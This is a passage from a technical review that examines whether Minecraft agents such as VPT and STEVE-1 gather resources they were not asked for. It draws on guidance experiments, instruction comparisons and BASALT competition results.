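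Lifshitz and colleagues had the same trouble with STEVE-1, and dealt with it by using classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation. During training, they blanked out the goal 10% of the time, so that the model also learned to act without one. When the agent plays, the model calculates two sets of scores for the possible actions at every step, one with the instruction and one without. A higher score means a more probable action. The agent then combines them:

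guided score = (1 + λ) × instructed score − λ × default score

The user chooses λ. At λ = 0 the agent uses the instructed scores as they are. The formula is easier to understand when rearranged:

guided score = default score + (1 + λ) × (instructed score − default score)

The method starts from the agent's default score and shifts it in the same direction as the instruction does, but 1 + λ times as far. *GATS* (2024), which uses the same technique for other language-conditioned agents, gives an equivalent formula that starts from the instructed score and adds λ times the difference between the instructed and default scores.

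Suppose an agent facing a tree can either attack it or do something else. With no goal it attacks with probability 0.8, which is odds of 4 to 1. Under "look at the sky" the probability falls to 0.6, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The scores are logarithms of probabilities, up to a constant, so adding scores means multiplying odds. The instruction has multiplied the odds by 1.5/4, or 0.375. Guidance with λ = 7 multiplies them by 0.375 eight times over:

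4 × 0.375⁸ ≈ 0.0016

This is a probability of about 0.2%. The agent had attacked the tree more often than not when given the same instruction, which now almost completely prevents the attacks.

However, the result depends on whether the instruction raises or lowers the probability that the agent attacks the tree. The table shows this probability when the default is 80% and the instruction lowers it, leaves it unchanged or raises it slightly.

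| λ | Instruction lowers it to 60% | Instruction leaves it at 80% | Instruction raises it to 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 80% | 85% |
| 1 | 36% | 80% | 89% |
| 3 | 7% | 80% | 94% |
| 7 | 0.2% | 80% | 98% |

Guidance doesn't change a habit that the instruction doesn't affect. If the training data contain even a weak accidental link between chopping and the sky, guidance strengthens it. So a copied habit should fade as researchers strengthen the instruction only if the instruction already discourages the habit a little.

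Real agents can also be far more certain than the one in this example. Jucys and colleagues observed a 99.99% probability of attacking in front of a tree. If an instruction halved the odds of attacking, that probability would fall only to 99.98%. With λ = 7, it would fall to about 97.5%, which is still very high. A log takes 60 attacks in a row, so if each step were independent, the agent at 97.5% would still chop wood, but it would need about seven seconds on average to get a log instead of three.

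### What the guidance experiment measured

Lifshitz and colleagues tested guidance by giving STEVE-1 specific instructions and varying λ. At the best settings, the agent collected 7.5 times as much dirt, 15 times as much wood and 23 times as many seeds on request as it did at λ = 0. When told to explore, it travelled 1.7 times as far. Performance on wood and dirt peaked at a λ of about 5 to 7 and then declined. Lifshitz and colleagues note that running around is close to what VPT does anyway, which probably explains the small gain in distance.

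Zhou, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *MineDreamer*, ran a similar test on an agent that generates an image of its next step and uses it as a goal. They ran ten episodes per task and started the agent in places that suited each task, such as a forest for chopping. With λ = 6 it collected 32 times as many seeds, 5 times as much wood and 7.3 times as much dirt as with λ = 0, and travelled twice as far. These results agree with the earlier ones, but the part of the agent that chooses actions uses STEVE-1's trained weights, so this is closer to a second measurement of the same model than to evidence from a new one.

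The increase in wood is a little surprising. If STEVE-1 had a strong habit of collecting wood, it should have collected plenty at λ = 0, especially when asked to. Lifshitz and colleagues also report that STEVE-1, when asked for wood, collected 4.9 times as much as a VPT agent with no goal. The two ratios suggest that at λ = 0 it collected only about a third as much as that VPT agent, though this figure is rough because the two comparisons may have used different prompts. Retraining may have weakened the habit of gathering wood, or at least made the agent worse at it, so STEVE-1's default may differ from VPT's free play. Testing this would require running STEVE-1 with its goal blanked out and counting what it collects.

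The experiment doesn't measure how much the agent gathers at each λ when the instruction asks for something else, which is the measurement that matters most here. Lifshitz and colleagues did count items under unrelated instructions, and found that the agent gathered less than VPT does without a goal, but they tested only λ = 6 for written instructions and 7 for video clips. They were studying whether people could steer the agent, so it made sense to use the settings that worked best. Counting the logs an agent gathers when told to "look at the sky" at λ = 0, 1, 3 and 7 would need no new training. If the count fell to zero as λ rose, the instruction was already discouraging chopping. If it stayed about the same, the instruction probably had little effect.

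### Why the habit can survive

An agent that gathers little under strong guidance may still have its gathering habit, because guidance doesn't change the model's weights. At every step the model still calculates its default scores, including a high score for attacking the tree if the habit is there, and the formula then corrects for them. If λ is set back to 0, the agent in the first example attacks the tree 60% of the time again. If λ is set to −1, the instruction drops out of the formula and only the default scores remain.

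Guidance can also reduce gathering by making the agent play badly. Zhou and colleagues found that performance declined when the guidance strength λ rose above 8, and they think too much guidance disrupts what the model has learned about the game. Such an agent might collect no wood under "look at the sky" because it could no longer chop a tree properly. To rule this out, one would need to check that it could still gather at the same λ when instructed to.

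Lifshitz and colleagues warn that biases from pretraining may remain after instruction training. Zhou and colleagues also trace the agent's tendency to ignore instructions to VPT's original training, and say that future work should remove it during fine-tuning instead of correcting for it during play. Park and colleagues later took a step in this direction. When training their Crafter agent to follow goals, they gave more weight to actions that their goal-free model had found hard to predict, since knowing the goal helps most there. The agent then spends less of its training relearning what it would have done without a goal. They still used guidance during play, however, so the two techniques would have to be tested separately to see whether the training changed the agent's default behavior or only made it more responsive to instructions.

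## Agents compared across instructions, including "look at the sky"

If an agent gathers out of habit, it should collect much the same items under every instruction. Researchers can test this by putting one agent in similar worlds, changing only the instruction, and counting the items it collects. Baker and colleagues did this with a version of VPT that takes text, and Lifshitz and colleagues did it with STEVE-1. Their counts are the closest existing evidence on whether agents gather things they don't need, although both teams were studying how well people could steer the agents.

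### Seven sentences for VPT

Many Minecraft players talk while they record, and about 17,000 hours of VPT's training videos came with captions. Baker and colleagues cut these videos into 30-second pieces and attached all the captions from each piece, plus the line before and the line after, to every frame in it. They then trained one of their smaller VPT models further to predict the player's actions from the text as well as the screen.

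The researchers tested the result with seven sentences that began with "I'm going to" and ended with "dig as far as possible", "collect dirt", "explore", "make a house", "collect seeds", "find water" or "chop wood". The agent played 1,000 five-minute episodes for each sentence. They recorded how far the agent got from its starting point and how many wheat seeds, oak logs and dirt blocks it collected.

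The model learned to treat these sentences as signs of what players tend to do around the time they say them, not as orders. A player who says "I'm going to explore" may well chop a tree on the way out, and an agent that does the same is imitating such players correctly. Some gathering under "explore" would therefore not be surprising, even from a model that used its text perfectly.

The instructions changed what the agent did. It travelled significantly farther when told to "explore" or "find water", and it collected more seeds, logs and dirt when told to collect each of them. Baker and colleagues note that it collected fewer oak logs under "find water", and they suspect this is because no trees grow in water. If they are right, the drop reflects where the agent was and is weak evidence about its inclination to chop.

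"Explore" is a better test, because an agent crossing land passes plenty of trees. The researchers comment only on the distance the agent travelled, and show its log count as an unlabelled bar in a chart. They single out "find water" for its low log count, which suggests that "explore" did not reduce chopping nearly as much. This is weak evidence that the agent kept its habit of gathering wood while exploring.

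The sentence about building a house had no visible effect. After watching videos, Baker and colleagues were not convinced that the agent took more steps towards building a house than it did under the other sentences. A house would have required gathering materials anyway, since the agent began with none. If an agent ignores its instruction, it will gather by default under any goal, and the number of logs it collects is then no evidence of how it treats goals. The researchers describe the steering as too weak to be practically useful. They couldn't get the agent to pick flowers or hunt animals by asking, although VPT does both without being asked.

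None of the seven sentences was blank, so the experiment doesn't show how much this version of VPT gathers when the text gives it no direction. With 1,000 episodes per sentence, a comparison with blank text could have detected quite small differences.

### Eleven goals for STEVE-1

Lifshitz and colleagues ran a similar comparison with more instructions and far fewer episodes. They gave STEVE-1 each of its eleven short goals in two forms, as typed words and as a video clip lasting less than a second. To find the clips, they used software to search a tenth of their recorded play for close matches to the words, then picked a clear example by hand. The agent played ten episodes of two and a half minutes for each goal, in the same set of worlds each time, which makes it less likely that results differ between instructions just because the agent started in a forest. For comparison, they ran 110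 episodes of a VPT agent with no goal.

In the reported results, STEVE-1 pursued an item less under unrelated instructions than the agent with no goal did. For example, it collected fewer logs when told to break a flower. If STEVE-1 had a standing tendency to gather resources, we would expect it to gather at about the usual rate under any instruction. This result is evidence against such a tendency, at least for wood and at the strong guidance settings used.

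However, the comparison is flawed because the agent with no goal was the version of VPT trained further on the opening minutes of new games, rather than STEVE-1 with its goal blanked out. That version collected over four times as many logs as the original VPT, so using it as the baseline favors STEVE-1. STEVE-1 was built from a different version of VPT, which had been through reward training, so some of the gap between the two agents may come from differences in their training.

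This doesn't justify dismissing the finding, because the model STEVE-1 was derived from also tended to collect wood. Jucys and colleagues saw a closely related model begin by collecting four logs. If STEVE-1 had kept this habit whatever its goal, the log counts would have clearly shown it.

The main results of Lifshitz and colleagues also allow a rough comparison that they don't make. With the relevant written instruction, STEVE-1 collected 4.9 times as much wood as the VPT agent with no goal, and 4.4 times as much as the text version of VPT when that was instructed to chop wood. Dividing 4.9 by 4.4 shows that the instructed text version collected only about 1.1 times as much wood as the agent with no goal. The same ratio is about 2.7 for seeds and 23 for dirt.

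These ratios are crude because the text version of VPT had twice as long to play, its researchers counted only oak logs, and the two teams kept their counts differently. But the pattern makes sense if VPT chops trees so readily that asking it to adds little, while it seldom digs up dirt unprompted. Wood counts are therefore the main evidence for whether a goal suppresses default gathering.

### What the agent did when shown the sky

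Lifshitz and colleagues show the log, seed and dirt counts under "look at the sky" only in bar charts, without the numbers. They do print success rates for another measure. They watched videos of the episodes in which the goal was a clip and judged how often the agent did each of the eleven tasks, including those it had not been asked to do. The table converts these rates to episodes out of ten and omits the columns for digging, flowers, exploring and swimming.

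| Goal clip | Broke wood | Got dirt | Got seeds | Broke leaves | Looked at sky | Opened inventory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look at the sky | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Explore | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Go swimming | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Go underwater | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Open inventory | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Dig | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Get dirt | 3 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
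| Break leaves | 4 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| Break wood | 10 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Collect seeds | 1 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Break a flower | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

When told to look at the sky, STEVE-1 did so every time and never broke wood. It collected dirt once and broke leaves once, possibly to clear its view. Across all five goals that need no gathering, it broke wood in one of fifty episodes.

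The agent gathered the wrong thing more often when its goal was to break or collect something else. In the fifty episodes with the five goals of breaking or collecting something other than wood, it broke wood eight times. Most of these were under "break leaves" and "get dirt", and leaves are usually attached to a tree. An agent with a general tendency to collect wood should have chopped about as often when exploring as when digging. The table fits better with an agent that confuses similar activities or hits whatever is next to its target.

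The result is also evidence against a "gather first" routine in STEVE-1. Such a routine would have produced a log or two near the start of most episodes, whatever the goal, and two and a half minutes is enough time for that. Retraining and guidance together seem to have stopped the four-log opening, but the data don't show which was responsible, because Lifshitz and colleagues ran every clip goal at the same guidance strength.

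Some of the five goals make chopping difficult, though. A swimming agent has few trees within reach, as VPT did when it was looking for water, and an agent with a menu open can't chop at all. The explore episodes are better evidence, since the agent had to cross land and was free to chop. It broke no wood and got no dirt or seeds in ten episodes. But it ended up swimming in nine of them, so it may have spent much of its time away from trees.

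In the ten sky episodes, tilting the view upwards takes a second or so, which leaves more than two minutes in which the agent could return to its usual behaviour. A strong habit of chopping when it has nothing else to do should have shown up in that time. But STEVE-1 receives the same goal at every step, so guidance keeps pushing it away from its default behaviour even after it has found the sky.

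### Why it opened the inventory

STEVE-1 opened its inventory in all ten sky episodes, which is the oddest result in the table. Players can turn logs into planks in the inventory, but STEVE-1 is unlikely to have been starting to craft, because it had broken no wood in any of these episodes and a single block of dirt can't be crafted into anything useful.

A more plausible explanation is that opening a menu was the closest STEVE-1 could get to standing still. While the menu is open, the movement keys don't move the player and the mouse moves a cursor instead of the view, so the sky stays on screen behind the menu. Because idle frames were removed from its training recordings, STEVE-1 rarely saw players just looking up, but it did see them moving a cursor around a menu for seconds at a time. If this explanation is right, the agent in the sky episodes found a substitute for waiting that involves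 no materials. Nobody has tested the idea, and it is also possible that the model's numerical summaries of the two clips happen to be similar. Either explanation could account for the agent looking at the sky in half of the episodes in which its goal was to open the inventory.

In three of the ten episodes, the agent also went swimming. An item counter would have recorded none of this behavior, only that the agent collected almost nothing across the ten episodes. A reader might then have assumed that the agent stood still and looked at the sky.

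### Looking up and chopping down

The agent also looked at the sky in eight of the ten episodes with the "break leaves" goal and three of the ten with "break wood". This makes it more likely that STEVE-1's training sometimes labelled chopping as a way to see the sky.

If that had happened often, the sky clip would have made chopping more likely than usual, and strong guidance would have amplified this until the agent chopped almost constantly. But the agent chopped in none of the ten episodes, so any accidental link the labels created was probably too weak to outweigh the many other ways of ending up with a view of the sky. The agent might behave differently at a guidance strength of zero, where the instruction does less to suppress its default behavior.

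Agents can also fail to gather a resource when asked to. Lifshitz and colleagues asked a version of STEVE-1 trained on less data to look up and punch a tree to get a log. It often looked into the air and punched nothing. With more training, the agent walked to a tree before looking up. They also found that an agent whose goal clip showed someone punching a cow might run to whichever animal was nearest and punch it. They relate such errors to goal misgeneralization and say the errors became less common with more training data.

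In the mistake with the tree, the agent was supposed to collect wood but looked at the sky, which is the reverse of unneeded gathering. An agent that misreads its goals would likely make errors in both directions, and a pull towards resources does not easily explain that pattern. However, the evidence is an anecdote about an early version, and the researchers do not report how often the mistake happened.

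### Dirt that nobody asked for

Dirt looks like an exception to the finding that unrelated instructions reduce gathering. Lifshitz and colleagues print counts only for dirt, under five written instructions.

| Written instruction | Average dirt collected | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| "break a flower" | 0.7 | −0.2 to 1.6 |
| "collect seeds" | 2.7 | 0.9 to 4.5 |
| "dig as far as possible" | 3.9 | 2.8 to 5.0 |
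| "get dirt" | 9.2 | 5.7 to 12.7 |
| A longer version with five phrases about dirt and digging | 26.7 | 19.9 to 33.5 |

The STEVE-1 paper doesn't give the amount of dirt collected by the agent with no goal, but it can be estimated. The paper reports that STEVE-1 collected 75 times as much dirt as that agent when given "the relevant text instruction", without specifying whether this was the short or the long instruction. The agent with no goal collected about 0.36 blocks per episode (26.7/75) if it was the long one, or 0.12 (9.2/75) if it was the short one.

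The comparison more likely used the long seed instruction, since the scale for seeds on its chart runs past 12. Agents collected 3.3 times as many seeds with the long instruction as with the short one, so they probably never came near 12 with the short one. The researchers presumably used the long wording for dirt too.

On either estimate, STEVE-1 collected more dirt when told to collect seeds than the other agent did when told nothing. The bottom of STEVE-1's interval, 0.9, is more than twice the other agent's 0.36. STEVE-1 also averaged more dirt under "break a flower", but that interval is wide enough to include no difference. So the general claim that the agent pursues an item less under unrelated instructions appears to be false for dirt.

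This is poor evidence that STEVE-1 seeks out dirt, because it may have collected the dirt by accident. Seeds come from grass, and both grass and flowers grow on dirt, so an agent with poor aim can dig up dirt while trying to collect them. Baker and colleagues blamed poor aim for the stray dirt that the text version of VPT collected. STEVE-1 uses the same mouse and keyboard controls and inherited much of its skill from VPT, so it probably has the same problem.

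Wood is much harder to collect by accident than dirt, because one or two stray swings will not break a log. If poor aim explains the extra items, they should be mostly dirt, with very few logs. STEVE-1 fits this pattern under the goals that need no gathering, where it collected dirt in three of fifty episodes and broke wood in one.

When the seed goal was a clip, the agent dug a hole in all ten episodes and got dirt in nine, but it got seeds in only five. Poor aim at the grass might explain a few blocks of dirt, but a hole in every episode looks more like a misunderstanding. A clip of someone hitting grass at their feet must look a lot like a clip of someone starting to dig, so the agent may have dug because it confused the two.

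The averages also don't show how the dirt was spread over the episodes. Under "break a flower", an average of 0.7 over ten episodes means seven blocks in all. If the agent had collected four blocks in one episode, three in another and none in the other eight, the interval would be about as wide as the published one, and two clumsy episodes would account for the whole result. An agent with a standing tendency to collect dirt should collect a little in most episodes, so the ten separate counts would be better evidence of the cause than their average.

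### How much the wording matters

The agent collected almost three times as much dirt with the long instruction as with the short one, though both had the same goal. Lifshitz and colleagues made the long versions by stringing related phrases together. They wrote them only for dirt, wood and seeds, not for "look at the sky" or "go explore". If a typed instruction for either of those goals failed to suppress gathering, a clearer wording might have worked, but the experiment didn't test this.

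The results in the large table come from clips, which STEVE-1 often follows better than words. The researchers suggest that the small model which turns words into clip summaries may lose part of the meaning, and that words are more ambiguous than a demonstration. A typed "look at the sky" might therefore change the default behaviour less than the clip did.

STEVE-1 doesn't need to have seen an instruction's exact words in training. It could still follow instructions to dig holes and get dirt after the researchers removed every instruction containing "dirt" or "dig", about a tenth of the total, from the examples used to train the small model. They attribute most of the agent's understanding of language to an existing model trained on Minecraft videos and their captions. "Look at the sky" is an ordinary phrase, so if the agent gathers resources when given that instruction, it's unlikely to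 be because it doesn't understand the phrase at all.

### What the scores leave out

An agent can very easily get a good automatic score for "look at the sky". Lifshitz and colleagues used software that compared the goal with every moment of an episode and kept the closest match. An agent could therefore glance up for a second, chop trees for the remaining two and a half minutes, and score as well as one that watched the sky throughout. This method is reasonable for a goal such as "chop a tree", which the agent either does at some point or doesn't. For the sky, the share of the episode spent looking up would be a much better measure, because time spent gathering would lower the score.

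The human judgements have a similar limitation because they record only whether the agent did something at all, so an episode with one broken log counts the same as an episode with ten. The researchers warn that these judgements are subjective and may contain errors. They also didn't publish a matching row for the agent with no goal, so we don't know how often it would have broken wood in the same worlds. It probably averaged no more than about three logs per episode, judging by the scale of the chart for written instructions and the 4.9-fold gain. If it collected some wood in most episodes, one in fifty is a large drop.

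The counts cover only logs, seeds and dirt. They leave out items such as stone, food, flowers, planks and tools, so an agent could spend an explore episode collecting flowers and hunting pigs without changing its scores. Each score is the most of an item that the agent held at one time. An agent that collected two logs, made planks from them and then collected two more would score two for wood. The researchers point out that this makes their figures a lower limit on what the agent gathered. An agent with a low score may therefore still have gathered many things it didn't need.

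Ten episodes per goal is also very few. If an agent does no chopping in ten episodes, its true rate could still be as high as one episode in four. Combining the five goals that need no gathering gives a more precise estimate, but it treats swimming and looking at the sky as the same test.

Lifshitz and colleagues also combine instructions in one other place. As they trained the model on more data, they tracked how many logs, seeds and dirt blocks it collected under the relevant clip and under all the other clips together. Under the relevant clips, wood and dirt stayed roughly level until the model had trained on 60 million frames, then rose quickly. They show the results for the other clips only as curves, which they don't discuss and which mix the sky with goals such as breaking leaves, under which the agent often breaks wood. Separate curves for each clip would show whether an agent that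 gets better at chopping also chops more when nobody has asked it to. A copied habit might well grow as the agent improves, since lack of skill is one of the things that limits it in a weak agent.

### Newer agents that follow instructions

Park and colleagues, who rebuilt STEVE-1 for the simpler game Crafter, compared their instructed agent with one that takes no instructions. They used five single-step tasks, including collecting a sapling and making wooden and stone tools, and started the agents with any items they needed. The instructed agent succeeded nearly every time and finished sooner. Every task was to obtain or make something, and the researchers measured only success and speed, so the comparison doesn't show what else either agent collected.

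Their system would suit a better test. They labelled their recordings with rules that recognise four kinds of event, one of which is movement. A researcher could give the agent a movement instruction and log its inventory at every step. Crafter runs fast enough to allow thousands of episodes.

The default behaviour in such a test would have a different origin from VPT's. Park and colleagues had too few recordings of people playing Crafter, so they used reinforcement learning to train an expert agent, then trained another agent to imitate it. The expert earned a point the first time in each episode that it reached one of 22 achievements, such as collecting a diamond, and nothing for repeating it. It therefore had a reason to collect a variety of things but little reason to hoard any of them. If the imitating agent still hoarded when given a movement instruction, human habits could not be the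 cause.

Hoarding would still be hard to identify, because spare materials make a Crafter player safer. The uninstructed agent built shelters, blocked monsters with objects, and made bridges over water and lava. An explorer with a few stones can do all of this, so a fair test would have to remove the dangers.

Park and colleagues turned off monsters and health loss for one task, in which the agent had to plant a sapling, wait 300 steps for it to ripen, and eat the plant. They did this so that the task would test planning instead of survival. With a single instruction, their agent succeeded in 66% of episodes. The long wait gives the agent time to gather things it has no use for, and it doesn't need spare stone for protection. The researchers report only whether the agent ate the plant, but anyone who reran the task could count what it collected while waiting.

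The company Pantograph has a more recent Minecraft model, which Alex, one of its founders, described on the forum Hacker News in July 2026. Pantograph trained it on about 500,000 hours of Minecraft video, roughly seven times as much as VPT. The model can fight monsters, build walls and explore until it finds something that matches a visual goal. It doesn't yet understand language, so it would need a picture of the sky instead of the instruction "look at the sky".

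According to Alex, the training videos include many modified versions of the game. Baker and colleagues kept only videos of survival mode. A model that has seen more kinds of play may have a weaker habit of starting every game by collecting wood, although most Minecraft videos could still begin that way. The Pantograph team devised its test environments after training the model, to find out what it could do. Alex gives no item counts for any goal, so it is unknown how the newer model behaves under a goal such as the sky. Repeating the STEVE-1 comparison on it would take little more than goal images and a log of the agent's inventory.

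## Tasks that supply the materials

In the instruction tests, STEVE-1 and the text version of VPT started with nothing, so they had to gather materials before they could build anything. An agent that already holds the right blocks has no such need. Three of the four BASALT tasks supply materials, and the fourth doesn't need any. The organisers ran BASALT as a competition in 2021 and 2022 to encourage methods that learn from human feedback. They published a lot about how the agents and some human players behaved, though they weren't studying unneeded gathering.

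### The rules and the starting items

*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports on the 2022 competition and includes the instructions that entrants received. The documentation for MineRL, the software that runs the tasks, lists the starting inventories. The organisers also recorded people doing the tasks. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes these recordings, and the last column of the table gives their average length.

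| Task | Starting items | Time limit | Average human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | None | 3 minutes | 60 seconds |
| MakeWaterfall | Water bucket, 20 cobblestone, stone pickaxe, stone shovel | 5 minutes | 84 seconds |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 64 fences, 64 fence gates, one each of carrot, wheat and wheat seeds | 5 minutes | 119 seconds |
| BuildVillageHouse | Stone axe, stone pickaxe, 64 each of 28 other items | 12 minutes | 391 seconds |

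In FindCave, the player starts on a grassy plain, looks for a cave, and presses Escape once inside. The task ends at the entrance, so the player doesn't need the torches and weapons that would help in exploring the cave. Proficient players typically need 72 seconds to make wooden tools, which is longer than the average person took to finish the whole task. Players therefore don't need to chop trees, unless leaves block the way. A player who has fallen into a pit may need a few blocks of dirt to climb out. Digging is harder to interpret than chopping, because an agent that digs down from the surface may be searching for a cave in a way the rules forbid, rather than collecting dirt.

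In MakeWaterfall, the player starts in the mountains with a water bucket, tools, and 20 blocks of cobblestone. The task is to build a waterfall and then end the episode at a spot with a good view of it. Emptying the bucket over a ledge is enough to make the waterfall. The player can use the cobblestone to climb or bridge gaps, and the tools to cut steps or clear a path for the water. Mining more cobblestone makes sense only if the 20 blocks are running out, and wood has no obvious use.

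CreateVillageAnimalPen requires a pen next to a village house with at least two animals of the same kind inside. With 63 fences and one gate, a player can enclose a square of 15 by 15 blocks. That is far more room than two animals need, so players have no reason to make more fences. Animals follow a player who is holding their favourite food, and holding the food doesn't use it up, so players don't need to harvest the village's crops. Doing so would also break the rule against harming the village. Players may level the ground and kill animals of the wrong kind that wander into the pen, and any meat they pick up from this is a by-product.

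BuildVillageHouse is the one task where crafting is clearly legitimate. The player has to build a new house in the style of the village, and starts with 64 logs of each of four kinds but no planks or doors. The instructions allow players to craft new blocks and break misplaced ones. The 256 logs make 1,024 planks, so a player who turns logs into planks and makes a door is doing the task. A program that counted all crafting as acquisitive would give a competent builder one of the worst scores. Chopping down trees isn't part of the task, except to clear the site. Gathering sandstone is less clear-cut, because someone building a large house in a desert village could run out of it.

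### What the judges scored

The organisers showed human judges pairs of videos in which two players attempted the same task from the same starting point, and the judges chose the better one or called a draw. From 3,049 of these comparisons, the organisers calculated ratings with TrueSkill, which infers skill from wins and losses, as chess ratings do. For each task, they subtracted the average rating and divided by the standard deviation, or by 1 if the standard deviation was less than 1. The table shows the 2022 results for the top two teams, two expert human players, an agent that chose actions at random, and the organisers' baseline, which was VPT trained to imitate the human recordings.

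| Player | FindCave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (winner) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| VPT baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| Random agent | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

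The humans did far better than any agent, but the scores don't show why. The baseline could have scored −0.43 on FindCave because it chopped trees, walked in circles or failed to recognise a cave. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) also point out in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that the scores have no meaning outside the group of players compared. A score of −0.32 means only that the baseline did slightly worse than the average player in that group.

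The judges also answered more specific questions, which Milani and colleagues list in full. For FindCave, these covered whether each player found a cave, how efficiently it moved, how well it searched, and which player seemed more human. None of the questions for the four tasks was about gathering. The closest was which player was better at removing unnecessary blocks from the house or never placing them, which concerns blocks left in the building rather than blocks in the inventory.

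Gathering could still have affected the scores indirectly. A judge might mark an agent down for wasting time chopping a tree, or might find it more human than one that keeps walking into a wall, since people chop trees in Minecraft too. If two agents both failed to find a cave, a judge might call a draw even if only one had chopped wood. Judges called draws in 28% of FindCave comparisons and 44% of comparisons for each of the two village tasks. They also recorded whether a player harmed the village, which would include taking logs from a house, but the same answer covers attacking villagers and trampling farms.

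The best agents would be poor evidence even if someone counted what they collected, because their designers had restricted what they could do. GoUp used VPT mainly to move the agent around, and combined it with image classifiers and hand-written scripts, including one that levelled the ground by digging or placing blocks. KAIROS, the team that won in 2021, trained its agent's navigation on human recordings after masking out every action except movement. While that part was in control, the agent could not have chopped a tree, even if the recordings showed players doing so. The plain VPT baseline is more informative because nobody had restricted its actions by hand.

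### Chopping trees before looking for a cave

*Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset* (2023) gives the clearest report of unneeded gathering in these tasks. In FindCave, an agent has three minutes to find a cave and does not need wood. The researchers further trained the organisers' version of VPT on FindCave recordings and watched many videos of the resulting agents. The extra training helped somewhat, but they write that it was "not rare" for an agent to begin by chopping trees.

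The researchers attribute this to earlier training on recordings of people trying to obtain a diamond, a goal that starts with gathering wood. The competition's organisers describe their baseline only as VPT retrained on the BASALT recordings, and VPT's original web videos of beginners' games are another likely source of the habit. In either case, the agent learned the habit in earlier training, and further training on the new task only partly replaced it. The researchers expected training on all the FindCave recordings to bring the agent closer to the task but to take much longer.

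The same researchers compared these agents with a search-based agent, the approach that UniTeam used in the competition. UniTeam's agent used VPT to summarise what was on the screen, looked for the most similar moment in recordings of people doing the task, and copied what the player did next. It searched again after 128 steps, or sooner if its situation had drifted too far from the recorded one. The researchers found that their search agent behaved much more as the task required than any of the imitation agents did, although it sometimes faced a cave and turned away before returning to it.

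This comparison is better evidence for a copied habit than for a general tendency to acquire things. If the chopping came from the actions VPT had learned, replacing them with the actions of cave-hunters should remove most of it. But the researchers don't say how often either agent chopped trees, how many logs it took, or whether it went back for more after setting off. "Not rare" could describe an agent that takes four logs and then searches for a cave, or one that spends all three minutes in the forest.

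A later test also leaves this open. *Zero-shot Imitation Policy via Search in Demonstration Dataset* (2024) evaluates agents on FindCave in twenty worlds and counts an episode as a success if the agent ends it inside a cave. An agent could chop wood for two minutes, find a cave in the third minute and still succeed. The paper also sorts frames from the task into two categories, exploring and being in a cave, with none for gathering.

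The judges' written comments might fill this gap. Each judge had to justify the choice of winner in at least 100 characters, and Milani and colleagues print one randomly chosen comment for each task. In the FindCave comment, the judge praises one player for exploring and criticises the other for standing idle. In the other three, judges criticise a player who couldn't climb a mountain, one who did nothing, and one who built a house from the wrong kind of block. None of the four mentions chopping or needless digging, but four comments out of 3,049 are too few to show that such behaviour was uncommon. All the comments are public, and those on FindCave total about 28,000 words. A quick search of them for "tree", "wood" and "dig" would show which videos to watch first.

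### What people did with the same tasks

Human recordings suggest that competent players rarely chopped a tree before looking for a cave, so an agent that does this is probably not imitating good play. The BEDD dataset contains 13,928 videos of the four tasks, or 361 hours of play, mostly by paid players with Minecraft experience. The players ended 93% of the FindCave episodes themselves, which the researchers treat as a sign of success, since the other episodes ended in death or ran out of time. The average FindCave episode lasted a minute, which leaves little time for making tools.

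Milani and colleagues describe one exception, a FindCave player who seems to be simply playing Minecraft, "making stone tools and such", instead of looking for a cave. They list this recording among a few kinds of odd episode that together make up less than 1% of the dataset. In 67 others, a player found a cave and explored it without pressing Escape, then left to look for more caves.

The 1% figure does not measure how often players gathered resources they didn't need. The researchers found the odd episodes by sorting the recordings on various measures and checking the extremes, not by watching the whole dataset. A player who spent ten seconds taking three logs and then found a cave would probably not have stood out. Since the recordings include every key press and mouse action, someone could search them for stretches of about 60 steps in which the player holds down the attack button, roughly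 the time needed to break a log by hand. The same search would work on an agent's videos if the agent's actions were available, allowing a direct comparison.

Several people who had finished their waterfalls didn't press Escape either, and at least one of them stared at the water for three minutes until time ran out. These players had plenty of time to gather resources but didn't. But an agent trained on their recordings would learn little from this, because BEDD's example training code deletes frames in which the player does nothing, as VPT's developers also did.

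### Asked for one tool, making another

When its developers supplied crafting materials, requests had no significant effect on the text version of VPT, and it often made a stone pickaxe when asked for a wooden one. The stone pickaxe was unneeded, and crafting it could even interfere with making the wooden one, because each pickaxe uses up two sticks. A model that copies players would naturally make the stone one, since a player holding cobblestone has usually made a wooden pickaxe already, so the behavior need not show a preference for better equipment.

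One could separate these explanations by supplying the materials for a useful item that players rarely make at that stage, such as a shield. An agent that copies people should rarely make one, while an agent that favors better equipment should make one if it knows how. The agent would also have to follow the request it is given, which might require classifier-free guidance, as in STEVE-1.

### Using up the blocks in a tower

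STEVE-1 sometimes collected logs before building a tower, but it needed them because it had no other source of blocks. Lifshitz and colleagues also had it collect dirt and then changed the goal to a tower. This is a more useful test, because after the change the agent was in much the same position as a builder with supplied materials.

Plots of the agent's average height and the number of items it held show that it collected dirt until its goal changed. Its height then rose quickly while its dirt count fell. The pattern was similar when the goal changed from collecting logs to making planks. The number of logs dropped at once, the number of planks increased, and the agent succeeded in 70% of episodes. An agent with a strong tendency to hoard dirt or wood should have kept collecting, and its counts would have fallen slowly or not at all.

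The count can fall even if an agent does some extra digging. An agent that places ten blocks and digs up two ends up with eight fewer, and the plot would look much like that of an agent that placed eight and dug up none. Recording blocks broken and blocks placed separately would show the difference.

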